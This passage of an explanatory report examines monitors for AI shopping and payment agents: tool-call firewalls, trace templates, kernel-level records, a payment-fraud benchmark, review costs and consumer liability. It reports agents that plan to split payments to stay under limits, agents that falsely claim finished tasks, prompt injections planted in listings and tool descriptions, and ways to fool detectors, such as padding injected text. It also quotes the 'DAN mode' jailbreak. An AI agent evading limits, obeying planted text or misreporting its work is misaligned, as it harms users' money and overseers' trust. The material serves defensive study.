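The payee's account number is the better thing to check there, and Dang's results support this. An attacker who could test 100 calls against the firewall worked out 88% of the allowed transitions near a given state, yet only 1.2% of attacks then succeeded, because the checks on arguments blocked the others. The loose comparison of free text was weaker, letting through 18% of attacks that substituted synonyms. Dang concludes that the defence ultimately depends on exact lists of permitted values. For the toner firm, that means a list of confirmed account numbers, which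 also means a person must approve the first payment to any new supplier.

An automaton can also come from a written policy. *Sapien* (2026) describes software that compiles a policy into an automaton and denies any call that doesn't match. The software records the values and order of earlier calls, so a policy for the firm could require the payment to use the account number that the supplier lookup returned. This approach needs no history of past runs, but somebody has to write down every sequence of calls the agent is allowed to make.

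### Why shopping is harder than paying invoices

An invoice agent has few legitimate sequences of tool calls, but a shopping agent has many. It might open two listings or 20, go back to the search, read reviews, or fill a cart and abandon it. A map of permitted sequences that allows all of this gives an attacker more options, but a stricter map blocks legitimate purchases that don't follow a known sequence.

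In Dang's tests, 15 tools and a memory of three calls allowed up to 15⁴ = 50,625 states, but the customer-service agent's records contained only 450. A travel planner with 32 tools filled 840 states, and the attack success rate rose to 8.6%. For a research agent with 64 tools and 1,120 states, the rate was 12.6%, about the same as with Aegis in the structured workflows. Dang didn't test invoice payment or shopping, though travel planning is probably a fair stand-in for shopping.

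An agent that shops through a store's web pages is harder to monitor because it uses the same few tools, such as click, type and scroll, for almost everything. Enlarging a photo and placing an order can both be calls to the click tool, so a map of tool names is of little use unless the monitor also reads what the agent clicked on.

*Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) reports more encouraging results. It extracted compact automata from agents' traces in eight datasets and used them to predict next steps and failures, and to stop failing runs early. Agents may be more regular than they look. But blocking an attacker who imitates an agent is harder than predicting what the agent will probably do, and an automaton that predicts well can still let many attacks through.

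A firm could let the agent search freely and apply the automaton only once the agent has a final cart. Checkout has few steps and is where the agent pays. Applying the automaton there would stop an agent that skips the price check, but not one that has already chosen the wrong cartridge because of a false listing.

### Do the calls make sense together?

An agent can call its tools in the usual order and still do the wrong thing, such as looking up one printer and buying a cartridge for another. *TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) uses templates to check for this. The software first works out from past runs which tools depend on which, and cuts each trace into short units. In one test system, a unit might consist of recording a patient's symptoms and then suggesting a hospital department. A language model summarises many such units into a rule, for example that knee or arm pain leads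 to orthopaedics.

The units in a new trace must have appeared before, and the values in them must fit the rule. If the agent sends a patient with foot pain to an ear, nose and throat clinic, the trace meets the first condition but not the second. The same method could in principle learn which cartridges the firm has bought for which printer. It would then catch a cartridge that doesn't fit the printer, which none of the spending limits can do. This would work only for printers with a purchase history.

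Liu and colleagues tested the templates on the clinic agent and an agent that submits procurement requests for a car manufacturer. They also had language models judge the traces without templates. The table gives the results for DeepSeek-V3, with false-positive rates calculated from the published precision, recall and accuracy.

| | Abnormal traces caught | Normal traces flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic, model alone | 77.7% | 5% |
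| Clinic, with templates | 96.3% | 3% |
| Procurement, model alone | 75.7% | 4% |
| Procurement, with templates | 93.3% | 7% |

The templates helped most when the order of calls was familiar but the values were wrong. In the clinic, DeepSeek-V3 caught 148 of those 150 cases with templates and 113 without. The procurement results are a more useful comparison for a firm that buys things, and there the templates improved detection but also increased false alarms. The templates also caught 132 of 140 disturbed sequences in an attack exercise at a technology company, but the agent there searched for software vulnerabilities and made no payments.

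*ChainWatch* takes a different approach and models the attack instead of the agent's normal work. It uses a hidden Markov model, which infers a series of unseen stages from a series of visible events. The six stages are reconnaissance, trust building, injection, escalation, lateral movement (spreading to other systems) and exfiltration (taking the data or money out). The software describes each call with 20 numbers, and the model then looks for the stages that best explain them. For stages s and observed calls o, it maximises

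π(s₁) · B(o₁ | s₁) · A(s₁, s₂) · B(o₂ | s₂) · … · A(sₙ₋₁, sₙ) · B(oₙ | sₙ)

where π is the probability of starting in a stage, A of moving from one stage to the next, and B of seeing such a call in that stage. With invented numbers, suppose the agent has been in trust building and now adds a new payee. Staying in that stage might have probability 0.7, and such a call there 0.05, which gives 0.035. Jumping to escalation might have probability 0.1, and such a call there 0.6, which gives 0.06. Taking this step alone, the model would choose escalation.

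Narayan and colleagues trace a bank fraud through the *ChainWatch* design. The agent checks the balance, lists the payees, adds a payee and transfers money. Adding the payee jumps two stages and triggers a warning, and the transfer triggers a block. But an honest first payment to a new supplier takes the same four calls. The model has no stage for honest work, and the nearest stage is trust building, which consists of harmless-looking calls. *ChainWatch* is still a design, with five worked scenarios, hand-chosen probabilities and no measured results, so nobody knows how often it would block honest payments.

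A language model can also judge the whole trace with no map, template or stages. This is the most flexible option for shopping, because the model can read the manager's request and check whether the purchase fits it. In Liu and colleagues' tests, the five models without templates had F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, from 0.51 to 0.87. *AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) notes that such judges can vary from run to run and that text in a tool's output can mislead them, which are weaknesses an automaton lacks. A seller can plant text aimed at both the shopping agent and the judge.

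### What each company can see

All these designs assume that someone has the trace. In a typical purchase several companies each hold part of it.

| Company | What it can see | What it usually can't see | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent provider | The request, the pages and tool results, every call | Payments outside its own agent | Any call, before it leaves |
| Wallet | Amount, payee, Payment Mandate, other payments from the same wallet | The listing and normally the cart | Release of the payment token |
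| Merchant | Its own pages, the cart, the order | The user's full request, visits to other stores | The order |
| Card network | Card payments across many banks and stores | The cart and the request | Use of the tokens it issues |
| Bank | All spending from the account | The cart and the request | A card payment or transfer |

The agent provider has the fullest view. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026) quotes a US appeals court's description of Comet, Perplexity's AI browser. When a user asks it to find something on Amazon, Comet takes screenshots, sends them to Perplexity's servers and gets back instructions on where to go next. Perplexity can therefore compare what the user asked for with what the agent did.

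The bank, at the other end, receives a request to approve $115 for Inkwell, with nothing about toner or the $120 limit. If Inkwell raised the total to $140, the payment would look just as ordinary to the bank. The card industry's draft framework would give the bank some of what the user authorised, but not the listing that misled the agent.

The bank's one advantage is that it sees every payment from an account, whichever agent sends it. If a firm uses two agents from different providers, and each sends $1,900 from the same account to the same new payee, each provider sees only one payment but the bank sees both. A wallet's operator sees both only if both agents use that wallet. The bank is therefore best placed to catch structuring, but it is often the worst placed to catch a purchase that nobody asked for, so a firm that wants protection against both needs more than one monitor.

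The parties that could run a monitor also have different interests. An agent provider that runs one is checking its own product, and Inkwell has no reason to flag its own false statement about the $60 cartridge. A firm that builds its own agent can run the gateway itself, but one that uses Muse depends mostly on Meta's Sentinel and on whatever the bank notices.

### What the operating system adds

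A complete trace of tool calls can still omit what a tool did. Bühler and colleagues explain that if an agent runs a script that reads secret keys and uploads them, the agent's log shows one command but none of the files or internet addresses involved. The malicious currency converter described earlier exploits the same omission. The operating system handles every file a program opens and every connection it makes, so a record at that level would show the theft.

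In *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, King, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared records of operating-system calls with the application's records, which include the user's prompt, the list of tools and the transcript. They collected both from 4,047 sessions of an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. Each session ran in its own container, a sealed-off environment on the computer, to keep its events separate from those of other sessions.

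Ten detectors then scored the sessions using one kind of record or both. The measure is AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a random attack a higher score than a random normal session. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The table shows the average AUROC of the ten detectors for four of the 12 types of attack.

| Attack | Application records | Operating-system records | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
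| Read credentials directly | 0.876 | 0.882 | 0.978 |
| Copy secrets quietly into a log | 0.586 | 0.976 | 0.970 |
| Plant instructions in retrieved references | 0.906 | 0.703 | 0.927 |
| Manipulate the agent's preferences | 0.687 | 0.701 | 0.834 |

The quiet theft never appears in the transcript, so detectors with application records did little better than chance. The planted references change only text, which leaves few traces in the operating system. The attack in the last row is probably the closest to a misleading shop listing, and neither record alone was good enough to detect it. That result comes from only 29 attack sessions.

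All ten detectors did best with both records when the attack types were familiar from training, and seven of the ten did when the types were unfamiliar. XGBoost, a standard statistical method, scored 0.750 with its better single record and 0.850 with both. A small Llama model that the team had trained on operating-system records alone had the highest score on unfamiliar attacks, 0.922. Three larger Qwen models that served as judges without such training improved by 8 to 21 percentage points when given labelled examples of other attacks, so the general instruction to look for an attack wasn't enough.

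Detectors can also learn quirks of one agent's software instead of signs of an attack. When King and colleagues switched to a different agent, one detector's score fell to 0.662. That detector had relied heavily on a count of temporary files, which the first agent always created and the second often didn't.

Simple rules may avoid that problem. Bühler and colleagues wrote fixed rules for operating-system calls, such as a ban on reading private keys. The rules flagged four of five categories of attack and raised no false alarms in 50 harmless runs. With so few runs, the actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 7%. The monitoring didn't measurably slow the agent.

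For payments, these records help mainly against stolen credentials. None of King and colleagues' attacks was a payment fraud, and their detectors classified sessions only after the sessions had ended, when a stablecoin payment would be irreversible. When a payment tool runs on the wallet company's server, as it often does, the records from the firm's computer show only an encrypted connection to the wallet, whether the $115 goes to Inkwell or to a thief. Only whoever runs the computer can collect the records, so the bank and the store cannot.

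### How a store learns that the buyer is an agent

A store can't keep a baseline for agents if it can't tell which customers are agents. An order that arrives through a commerce protocol is labeled as an agent's, but most agent orders come through ordinary web pages. A browser sends the website a line of text naming the browser, and any program can send the same line. An agent on the user's own computer may also share the user's login and internet address.

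A valid signature on a web request, as in Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, shows the store which registered agent is buying, so the store can compare the order with that agent's earlier ones. The store learns much less from an unsigned request, which could come from a person or an unregistered agent.

Agents also have a reason to stay anonymous if stores turn them away. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025, objecting that Comet used an AI agent to log into customers' accounts, according to an alert for retailers by Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues (2026). Amazon also alleged that Perplexity had disguised Comet as a human user to get past its barriers, according to Mondaq. Perplexity replied that Amazon was trying to suppress a rival product that undermined its advertising. On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction that would have kept Comet off Amazon while the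 case continued.

The Ninth Circuit appeals court lifted the injunction on 4 August. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that Amazon was unlikely to win under the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act or California's equivalent. Those laws forbid unauthorised access to computers, and the court held that when a user sends the agent to Amazon, the user, not Perplexity, accesses the site. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or intruder* (2026) notes that the question was new and that the court decided it on the facts presented. The answer might differ for another agent, for example one that shops on its provider's computers with less direction from the user.

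On 10 September the appeals court rejected another attempt by Amazon to block Perplexity's Comet (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Judge Milan Smith had written in August that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology". *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by 21 September Amazon had returned to court, alleging that Perplexity had told the Ninth Circuit something its own servers contradicted. Amazon had also blocked Meta's Muse from its store.

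The August ruling limits how Amazon can use hacking law against Perplexity, but it doesn't stop stores from refusing agents they recognise. If many stores do, signing puts honest agents at a disadvantage, and the stores lose the information they need to tell a misled agent from a normal one.

### What monitoring reveals about the user

Monitors work best with the fullest records, but those records are also the most intrusive. Comet's screenshots can show whatever else is on the page, such as past orders or a home address. Liu and colleagues left out the agent's prompts and reasoning because these are often confidential, but the tools' inputs and outputs in their clinic still contain patients' symptoms. The forensic snapshots AWS recommends copy the agent's entire memory.

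Secure logs can also make it hard to erase personal data. Dang's firewall stores each blocked call with its arguments, and every entry contains a hash of the one before, so nobody can delete an entry without breaking the chain. This is useful in a dispute but causes a problem if a blocked call contained a customer's address and the customer asks the firm to erase it. A log could store such details separately and keep only a hash of them in the chain.

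AP2 instead shows each company only what it needs for its own check. If a mandate hid the names of approved stores behind plain hashes, Inkwell could guess them by hashing a list of its rivals' names and looking for matches. AP2's security and privacy rules therefore require every such hash to include random text, called a salt. The approval screen's software may also insert dummy hashes, so that a store can't count how many others are on the list.

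A monitor could work with less than the full record. The statistical detectors in King and colleagues' study used 86 numbers per session, such as counts of files and connections, and no file names or message text. That protects the user's privacy fairly well, but a count can't show that a payment went to the wrong account. To catch that, the monitor could run on the firm's own computer, compare the payee with the confirmed list there, and send the wallet only a yes or no. The wallet would then have to trust the firm's software, much as stores already trust an agent company that signs for its users.

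In a dispute, companies can combine the pieces using the hash that AP2's two mandates share. Combining them earlier, so that a bank could look at the toner order before approving $115, requires a separate agreement between the companies. AP2 permits such agreements but sets no rules for them.

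## How much do such monitors catch, and what does that cost?

Researchers tested most of the monitors described so far on hijacked agents, not on payment fraud. *Agentic Commerce Bench* (Srivastava and Paul, 2026) tests detectors on payments by simulated agents that buy small online services. It adds twenty kinds of fraud to some of the sessions and counts how many of each kind the detectors flag.

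The sessions are synthetic, but the prices and the rate of failed payments come from a working payment system with 1,647 services on sale and 1,068 recorded payments. Only six agents made those payments, and one made 81.6% of them. All the simulated payments use x402, so they are tiny and irreversible.

### Which fraud a detector can see

Srivastava and Paul sort the evidence of a fraud into five levels:

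| Level | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Agent | Its stated reasoning and the text it has read |
| Payment request | Amount, payee and identifiers, and how they compare with the agent's earlier payments |
| Payment rail | Whether the money moved |
| Counterparty | The seller's usual price, address and record |
| User | What the user authorised and what the user's other agents have spent |

The detectors in the test check only the agent's reasoning and the payment request, and each is judged only on frauds it could detect from the data it checks. For example, if an attacker swaps the payee's address after the agent has chosen a seller, the agent's reasoning contains no sign of the swap, so a detector that checks only the reasoning gets no score for that fraud rather than a zero. This is a fair way to compare detectors, but a firm deciding whether it is safe should also count the frauds that none of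 its detectors could detect, because it loses money to those too.

In one of the twenty frauds, the seller takes the full price and delivers a cheaper version of the service. This fraud is invisible at all five levels, so it serves as a control. A sound test should flag it about as often as honest sessions.

Srivastava and Paul set the thresholds using only honest sessions, and let the detectors send up to 10% of them for review. The detectors then sent 6.5% of new honest sessions for review, and 7.6% and 7.2% in two repeats with fresh traffic. The 10% limit applies to the detectors' combined score. When seven detectors each had their own 10% limit, together they sent 47% of sessions for review.

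### What the detectors caught

| Kind of session | Sessions | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Agent claims an identity that doesn't match its login | 31 | 100% |
| Seller provokes repeat payments | 28 | 100% |
| Someone reuses an old payment request | 23 | 96% |
| Payment exceeds the agent's limit | 29 | 90% |
| Payments creep upwards | 26 | 89% |
| Agent plans to evade a limit | 29 | 72% |
| Agent's payment contradicts its stated intention | 46 | 59% |
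| Structuring | 30 | 53% |
| Seller adds fees in stages | 40 | 43% |
| Agent obeys a planted instruction | 40 | 38% |
| Tool description contains a planted instruction | 26 | 35% |
| Agent pays unusually often | 37 | 11% |
| **Honest session** | **1,821** | **6.5%** |
| Seller charges this buyer more than others | 34 | 6% |
| Attacker swaps the payee | 35 | 6% |
| Payment disguises the service bought | 35 | 6% |
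| Seller delivers a cheaper service (control) | 25 | 4% |
| Genuine seller overcharges | 36 | 3% |
| Agent buys outside its usual field | 32 | 3% |
| Seller invents a fee | 37 | 0% |
| Agent spreads payments over many payees | 27 | 0% |

The detectors did no better than chance on the eight frauds listed below the honest sessions in the table. Each figure comes from about 30 sessions, so it can be off by as much as 19 percentage points. The detectors flagged one of the 36 overcharges, so the true rate could be as high as about 15%. The 11% for unusually frequent payments is four of 37 sessions, too few to distinguish from the rate for honest sessions. The gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be due to chance.

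The two perfect scores come from easy tests. A monitor can spot a mismatched identity with a single comparison between the name the agent gives and the account it logged in with, and honest agents never fail this check. *Securing Agentic Commerce Through Behavior-Aware Fraud Detection and Cybersecurity* (Ogunsusi, 2026) reports 100% detection of purchases outside an agent's permitted scope. Those simulated attacks are similarly easy to catch because they break a rule that the system checks directly.

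The other perfect score comes from a check for duplicate charges, which looks for two payments with the same purchase identifier. Without that identifier, paying twice for one data request looks the same as paying once for each of two requests. The check also flagged 410 of the 411 sessions in which the agent paid twice though nobody was cheating. Its flags therefore don't distinguish a dishonest seller from a lost reply, but the buyer wants the second payment stopped in either case.

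Accidental double payments may be a bigger problem than the few documented losses suggest. In the simulated traffic, 20.3% of payments fail, agents retry 70% of those, and 65% of the retries pay a second time because they carry a new payment key. That is about nine double payments per 100 purchases. The failure rate comes from real payments, but those were made by very few agents.

The 6% for swapped payees is also less worrying for a firm that buys from a few known suppliers, because it can keep a list of approved payees. Such a list blocked every redirected payment in Louck and colleagues' test of AP2. An agent that buys from any service it finds in an open catalogue has no such list.

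Srivastava and Paul work for Gordon AI, which runs a payment system for agents and publishes the detectors they tested. The company has reason to show that agents need protection, but less reason to publish poor results for its own detectors. Its page about a detector for a previous version of the benchmark, *acb-guard-session-graph-rf*, reports much better results for the company's full set of detectors, with an F1 score of 0.93 and no false alarms. That version had 15 attack scenarios, and at least one was very easy to spot because the agent searched for services 15 times before making one payment, while an honest agent searches about once per payment. The newer benchmark requires every fraud to overlap with honest behaviour, which probably explains much of the drop.

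### Why an overcharge looks like an honest price

Suppose the data company from the x402 example quotes one cent for its printer compatibility table but charges the firm's agent 1.3 cents. The company is genuine, the money goes to its real address and the agent gets the table, so identity checks don't catch the overcharge.

A price check has to allow for honest price changes. In the benchmark's honest sessions, 14.6% of purchases cost at least 15% more than the quote, 4.8% cost at least 45% more, and the largest increase was 110%. The dishonest sellers charge between 15% and 70% more. A rule that flagged every increase of at least 15% would catch all of these overcharges, but it would also flag 14.6% of honest purchases. With the 10% review budget, the price check allows increases of up to 45%, so the 1.3-cent charge passes.

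This doesn't fully explain a detection rate of 3%. If the overcharges were spread evenly between 15% and 70%, almost half would exceed the 45% tolerance. The detectors flag a session based on their combined score, so a high price alone may not trigger a review.

The result also depends on how much honest prices vary in the simulation. Srivastava and Paul deliberately made honest and dishonest prices overlap, because a threshold placed in a gap between them would separate them perfectly and prove nothing. But if real sellers on a given payment system stick closely to their quotes, overcharges there would be easier to catch than the benchmark suggests.

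A better price check would use a reference from outside the transaction, such as the seller's advertised price over time. A patient seller can slowly raise its charges to one agent until they look normal, but changing its advertised price changes it for every buyer. Srivastava and Paul consider this their detectors' largest unused source of evidence.

The agent's own software can make a simple version of this comparison. *Agent Money Benchmark* (2026) suggests checking past receipts for the same item and comparing each quote with the seller's list price. Repeat charges and prices above list made up 112 of the 141 scam events it recorded. These checks matter much more for some models than others. GPT-6 Astra passed all 26 tasks involving dishonest sellers, while GPT-6 Luna passed two. Claude Opus 5.5 declined all nine requests to pay again for data it already had, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 paid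 all nine times.

A checkout protocol makes overcharging easier to detect because it ties the quote to a particular order, so software can compare the charge with the quote without guessing what a normal price increase is. This comparison doesn't show whether the quote was fair.

### Why a jailbreak scanner found nothing

Garak, a widely used scanner from NVIDIA, has detectors for jailbreaks, which are texts that get a model to ignore its safety rules. In the benchmark, these detectors caught none of four types of fraud that can show in an agent's reasoning: obeying a planted instruction, planning to evade a limit, contradicting its stated intention, and following a poisoned tool description.

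A separate check showed that the scanner was working, because it gave the maximum score to a sentence in which the agent announced that it was in "DAN mode", a well-known jailbreak, and would ignore all restrictions. It gave zero to a sentence in which the agent planned to split a payment into three to stay under its limit. That plan is a clear sign of structuring, but the sentence contains no jailbreak language. Agents also have legitimate reasons to mention splitting a bill, so a scanner built for another purpose would not be expected to flag it.

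A language model acting as a judge did the reverse, scoring the plan to split the payment at 0.95 and the jailbreak at zero. Across the four frauds, it caught 26% on average and wrongly flagged 13.3% of honest reasoning. A list of patterns that Srivastava and Paul wrote for payment fraud caught 20% and raised no false alarms on 80 honest texts. With a sample that small, its true false-positive rate could still be as high as 3.8%.

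The judge did worst when the agent's payment contradicted its stated intention, catching only 5% of these cases. It received the intention but not the payment, so it could not compare them. This is a good reason to give a monitor both, although the benchmark has no detector that compares them directly.

The 758 pieces of reasoning in these comparisons contain only 51 different strings, and the test used only one group of garak's detectors. The results show that a firm can't rely on a jailbreak scanner to catch payment fraud, but other security tools might do better.

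### What 44% recall means when fraud is rare

Recall, the share of frauds that the detectors flag, depends on how many honest sessions a firm is willing to review. Srivastava and Paul set four limits on these reviews, and for each one they refitted the detectors that read payment requests. The table applies their results to 100,000 sessions, assuming 100 are fraudulent.

| Review budget | Recall | Frauds flagged | Honest sessions flagged | False alarms per fraud found |
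|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.26 | 26 | 1,000 | 38 |
| 5% | 0.44 | 44 | 5,000 | 114 |
| 10% | 0.44 | 44 | 6,490 | 148 |
| 20% | 0.69 | 69 | 20,000 | 290 |

The 10% row uses the measured false-positive rate of 6.5%, and the other rows assume that the detectors use the whole budget. The detectors catch no more fraud when the budget doubles from 5% to 10%. When it doubles again to 20%, they catch 25 more frauds but raise many more false alarms.

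For a fraud rate π, recall R and false-positive rate F, the share of alarms that are real is

πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

With π = 0.001, R = 0.44 and F = 0.065, this comes to 0.0067, so fewer than one alarm in 100 is real. For half the alarms to be real at the same recall, the detectors would have to flag no more than about one honest session in 2,270.

The fraud rate of one in 1,000 is an assumption, since nobody has published a rate for agents. Online merchants report a much higher rate for orders in general, which Payments Industry Intelligence's *E-commerce payments enter the age of managed complexity* puts at 3.5% in a 2026 industry survey. At that rate, the detectors would flag 1,540 frauds and about 6,270 honest sessions, or about four false alarms for each fraud caught.

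The kind of fraud matters just as much. The 44% figure pools many kinds in roughly equal numbers. If all 100 frauds were overcharges by genuine sellers, the detectors would find about three. The rates in the longer table above average only about 38%, probably because the two figures cover slightly different sets of sessions.

Detectors of hijacked agents have the same problem. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026) examined one that gave a random attack a higher score than a random harmless session 87.9% of the time. They calculated that if 2% of sessions contained a successful attack, it would still raise 12.2 false alarms for every correct one. In the eleven earlier evaluations they audited, attacks or anomalies made up at least 16% of the test data, which makes the share of correct alarms look much higher than it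 would be in use.

That detector flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless sessions and 38.7% of harmless sessions designed to resemble attacks. A firm whose agents often do unusual but legitimate things would therefore get many more false alarms than one whose agents only pay routine invoices.

Monitoring is more useful when the problem is common. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) describes a detector for customer-service agents that claim to have finished a task when they haven't. The detector flagged 10% of runs and caught 72% of the false claims. Half of its flags were correct, which implies that about 7% of the runs contained a false claim. A purchasing agent may well make mistakes that often, so a monitor might be worth running to catch them even if sellers rarely cheat the agent.

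### When a review costs more than the payment

The median payment in the benchmark's production data is $0.007, and 99% of payments are $0.25 or less. Srivastava and Paul assume that the time a person spends reviewing one alarm costs $1, which is 143 times the median payment. Running the detectors on the test sessions cost $130 or $138 (the paper gives both figures), mostly for reviews, to protect $18 in payments. Even at $0.10 per review, the total cost was 1.3 times the value of the payments.

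Larger payments change the result:

| Median payment | Cost as a multiple of all payments |
|---|---|
| $0.007 | 7.2 |
| $0.05 | 1.2 |
| $0.50 | 0.30 |
| $5 | 0.22 |
| $500 | 0.21 |

Srivastava and Paul put the break-even point near $0.05. Their definition is generous because it compares the cost with the total value of payments, not with the fraud that the detectors stop. Few businesses would spend $1.20 to protect $1.20 in payments, most of them legitimate. At the other end of the table, costs equal to 21% of sales would ruin most shops. Most of that cost is missed fraud, and about a fifth of the test sessions contain an attack, far more than a normal shop would see.

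In the earlier example, reviewing all 6,538 alarms at $1 each costs $6,538 and finds 44 frauds, or about $149 per fraud. The reviews save money only if the frauds they find would have cost more than that on average. Stopping a fraudulent $115 toner order saves less than that, even if the firm would have lost the whole amount. If 3.5% of sessions are fraudulent, the cost drops to about $5 per fraud, and reviewing toner orders is clearly worthwhile. Merchants may also save the cost of a dispute, which averages more than $80 according to Payments Industry Intelligence.

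It is unclear how typical a $0.007 payment is. Forkast reports that x402 had carried about $15.0 million in 109.6 million payments by 21 April 2026, an average of 14 cents. Those totals come from Visa's *Agentic Payments*, which excludes activity identified as tests or wash trading, in which someone pays themselves to inflate the numbers. A few large payments can raise an average well above the median, so the 14-cent average may be consistent with a typical payment of $0.007.

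Much of the remaining traffic on x402 may not be real commerce either. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) traced 136.7 million x402 payments worth $44.1 million on the Base network. About 85% of the payments went from a wallet to itself or stayed within a group of linked wallets. Some of those groups may belong to companies that hold wallets for many real customers, but the payments are poor evidence of what independent agents buy. The agent orders that Forter counts in online stores are much larger, with nearly half costing between $50 and $200.

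For payments below a cent, the only affordable checks are automatic. Software can refuse a duplicate charge on its own, and a mistaken refusal delays the agent but doesn't cost the firm a dollar. Srivastava and Paul suggest having a person review the agent, rather than individual payments, once enough suspicious activity has built up. How much evidence should trigger a review is still an open question. Waiting for ten suspicious payments risks ten cents if each payment is one cent, but $1,150 if each is a $115 toner order.

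### Can a monitor work without reading the calls?

A monitor that used only the pattern of calls would intrude much less on users' privacy. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) measured how much less it would detect. The main data were 605 normal sessions and 3,797 attacks, from agents working on 80 tasks such as managing files and calendars.

One set of detectors received only metadata: the name of each tool, the length of its response, and a number computed from the arguments that doesn't reveal their content. Another set received the text of the arguments and responses. The table gives the AUROC (0.5 is no better than guessing) for the same type of neural network with each kind of data.

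| What the detector receives | Tested on new tasks | Tested on a random split |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 0.640 | 0.898 |
| Contents | 0.891 | 0.992 |

The random split puts some sessions from each task in the training data and others in the test data. A detector can then recognise the task from its tools and do well without learning what an attack looks like. This inflated the metadata score by 25.8 percentage points and the content score by 10.1. A firm that buys a monitor should therefore ask whether the seller tested it on tasks that were not in its training data.

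Knowing the order of the calls added little. The best detector, with an AUROC of 0.975, combined the contents of all the calls in a session and ignored their order. The best neural network that used the links between calls scored 0.917, compared with 0.896 for one that did not.

This weakens the case for watching sequences, but the result may be due more to the attacks than to the monitoring. The attackers in this dataset changed the arguments and responses while the agents mostly kept using the normal tools, so the order of calls contained few clues. In Dang's tests, where attacks often changed the order, a map of permitted sequences was much more effective. Changing a supplier's account resembles the attacks in Zavrak's data, because only the account number is wrong.

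Even with the contents, small changes were hard to find. In one run, the detector caught 87% of attacks that altered both arguments and responses but only 37% of those that altered arguments alone, a small sample of 57. All the attacks targeted one model, while the normal sessions came from eight, so the detectors may partly have learned that model's writing style. They also classified each session only after it had ended, too late to stop a payment.

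Detectors that don't read the contents of tool calls have done better on other data. Abbasi and colleagues trained three on tool names, numbers of arguments, response lengths and similar features, and got AUROCs from 0.83 to 0.94 on AgentDrift, a collection of simulated hijacked agents. But none of the detectors trained on AgentDrift, including those that read the text, did better than chance on AgentDojo, a second collection.

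The detectors had largely learned quirks of the datasets instead of signs of an attack. In AgentDrift, attacked sessions tended to have short tool responses. Adding 1,200 characters to the planted text cut one detector's recall from 77% to 3% and another's from 68% to zero. An attacker could easily do this, although the researchers didn't test whether the longer text would still fool an agent. In AgentDojo, five fixed phrases appeared in 99.6% of successful attacks and in no harmless session, so a text detector could score almost perfectly just by finding those phrases.

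Session length is no more dependable as a sign of failure. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, studied agents that failed customer-service tasks without reporting an error. Failed runs tended to be longer on airline tasks, where transcript length identified them with an AUROC of 0.740. On retail tasks they were slightly shorter, and the AUROC was 0.456, a little worse than guessing.

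Of the monitors in Abbasi and colleagues' study, AlignmentCheck performed best across the two collections. It is a set of instructions from Meta that has a language model judge whether each action serves the user's request. The model reads the request, the tool names and the arguments, but not the tools' responses, so it doesn't need to see the seller's text. AlignmentCheck's AUROC on AgentDojo was 0.93 without training on either collection. At a 2% attack rate, about one alarm in ten would be real with an open Llama model making the judgments. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, about one in three would be real on AgentDojo, but only one in 20 on AgentDrift.

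The amount and payee of a payment are in the contents of the tool call, so a monitor that sees only tool names can count payments but can't detect an overcharge or a changed account number. With the amount, payee and purchase identifier, it can catch duplicates and enforce limits without reading any messages. To judge whether an agent bought the toner its manager wanted, the monitor also needs the manager's request.

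## Who bears the loss when an agent exceeds its instructions?

When a bad purchase gets past every limit and monitor, somebody has to pay for it. Suppose a user tells an agent to buy toner for at most $120. The agent signs up for a toner subscription at $119 a month and pays for the first delivery. The store described the subscription honestly, and nobody stole a password or planted text to mislead the agent. The agent misunderstood, and the user doesn't want the subscription.

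The store could take the toner back, the bank could refund the payment, or the agent's provider could compensate the user. If all three refuse, the user loses $119, or $1,428 if nobody notices for a year. This example uses a consumer because many of the rules below don't protect businesses such as the toner firm.

### Paying by debit card in the United States

Regulation E is the federal rule for debit cards and other electronic transfers from consumers' bank accounts. It defines a transfer as unauthorised if someone other than the consumer started it without actual authority and the consumer got no benefit from it. The definition excludes transfers by anyone to whom the consumer gave the card, login or other means of access, until the consumer tells the bank that this person may no longer make them. The official commentary applies this exclusion to a relative or co-worker who spends more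 than the consumer allowed, which makes the consumer "fully liable".

An AI agent isn't a person in law, so either the user started the $119 payment using software, or the agent's provider started it using access the user had supplied. The user probably bears the loss under either reading.

A user who never gave the agent a means of payment has a better case. Geoffrey Fowler, whose agent bought eggs without asking, had given it logins to grocery sites that had his cards on file. The bank could argue that such a login is a means of access to the account, and the customer could argue that it only gives access to a shopping site.

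The bank normally bears most of the loss if a criminal gets the card or login from the consumer by fraud, for example with a fake agent. The consumer then owes at most $50 if they report the theft within two business days of learning of it, and up to $500 if they report it later. The consumer's liability can be unlimited for transfers made more than 60 days after the bank sends a statement showing the first fraudulent transfer. A bank can't raise these caps in its terms or because the consumer was careless.

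A hijacked agent falls between these cases, because an attacker who plants text in a listing causes the payment without ever holding the user's login. The wording of Regulation E doesn't settle who started the transfer. The user can argue that the attacker did, and the bank can answer that the user's own agent did.

The user has stronger rights over the renewals. Regulation E requires the consumer to authorise recurring transfers in a signed or similarly authenticated record, and an agent ticking a box may not meet that requirement. The user can also stop the next payment by telling the bank at least three business days before it is due. These rights should limit the loss to the first $119.

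### Paying by credit card

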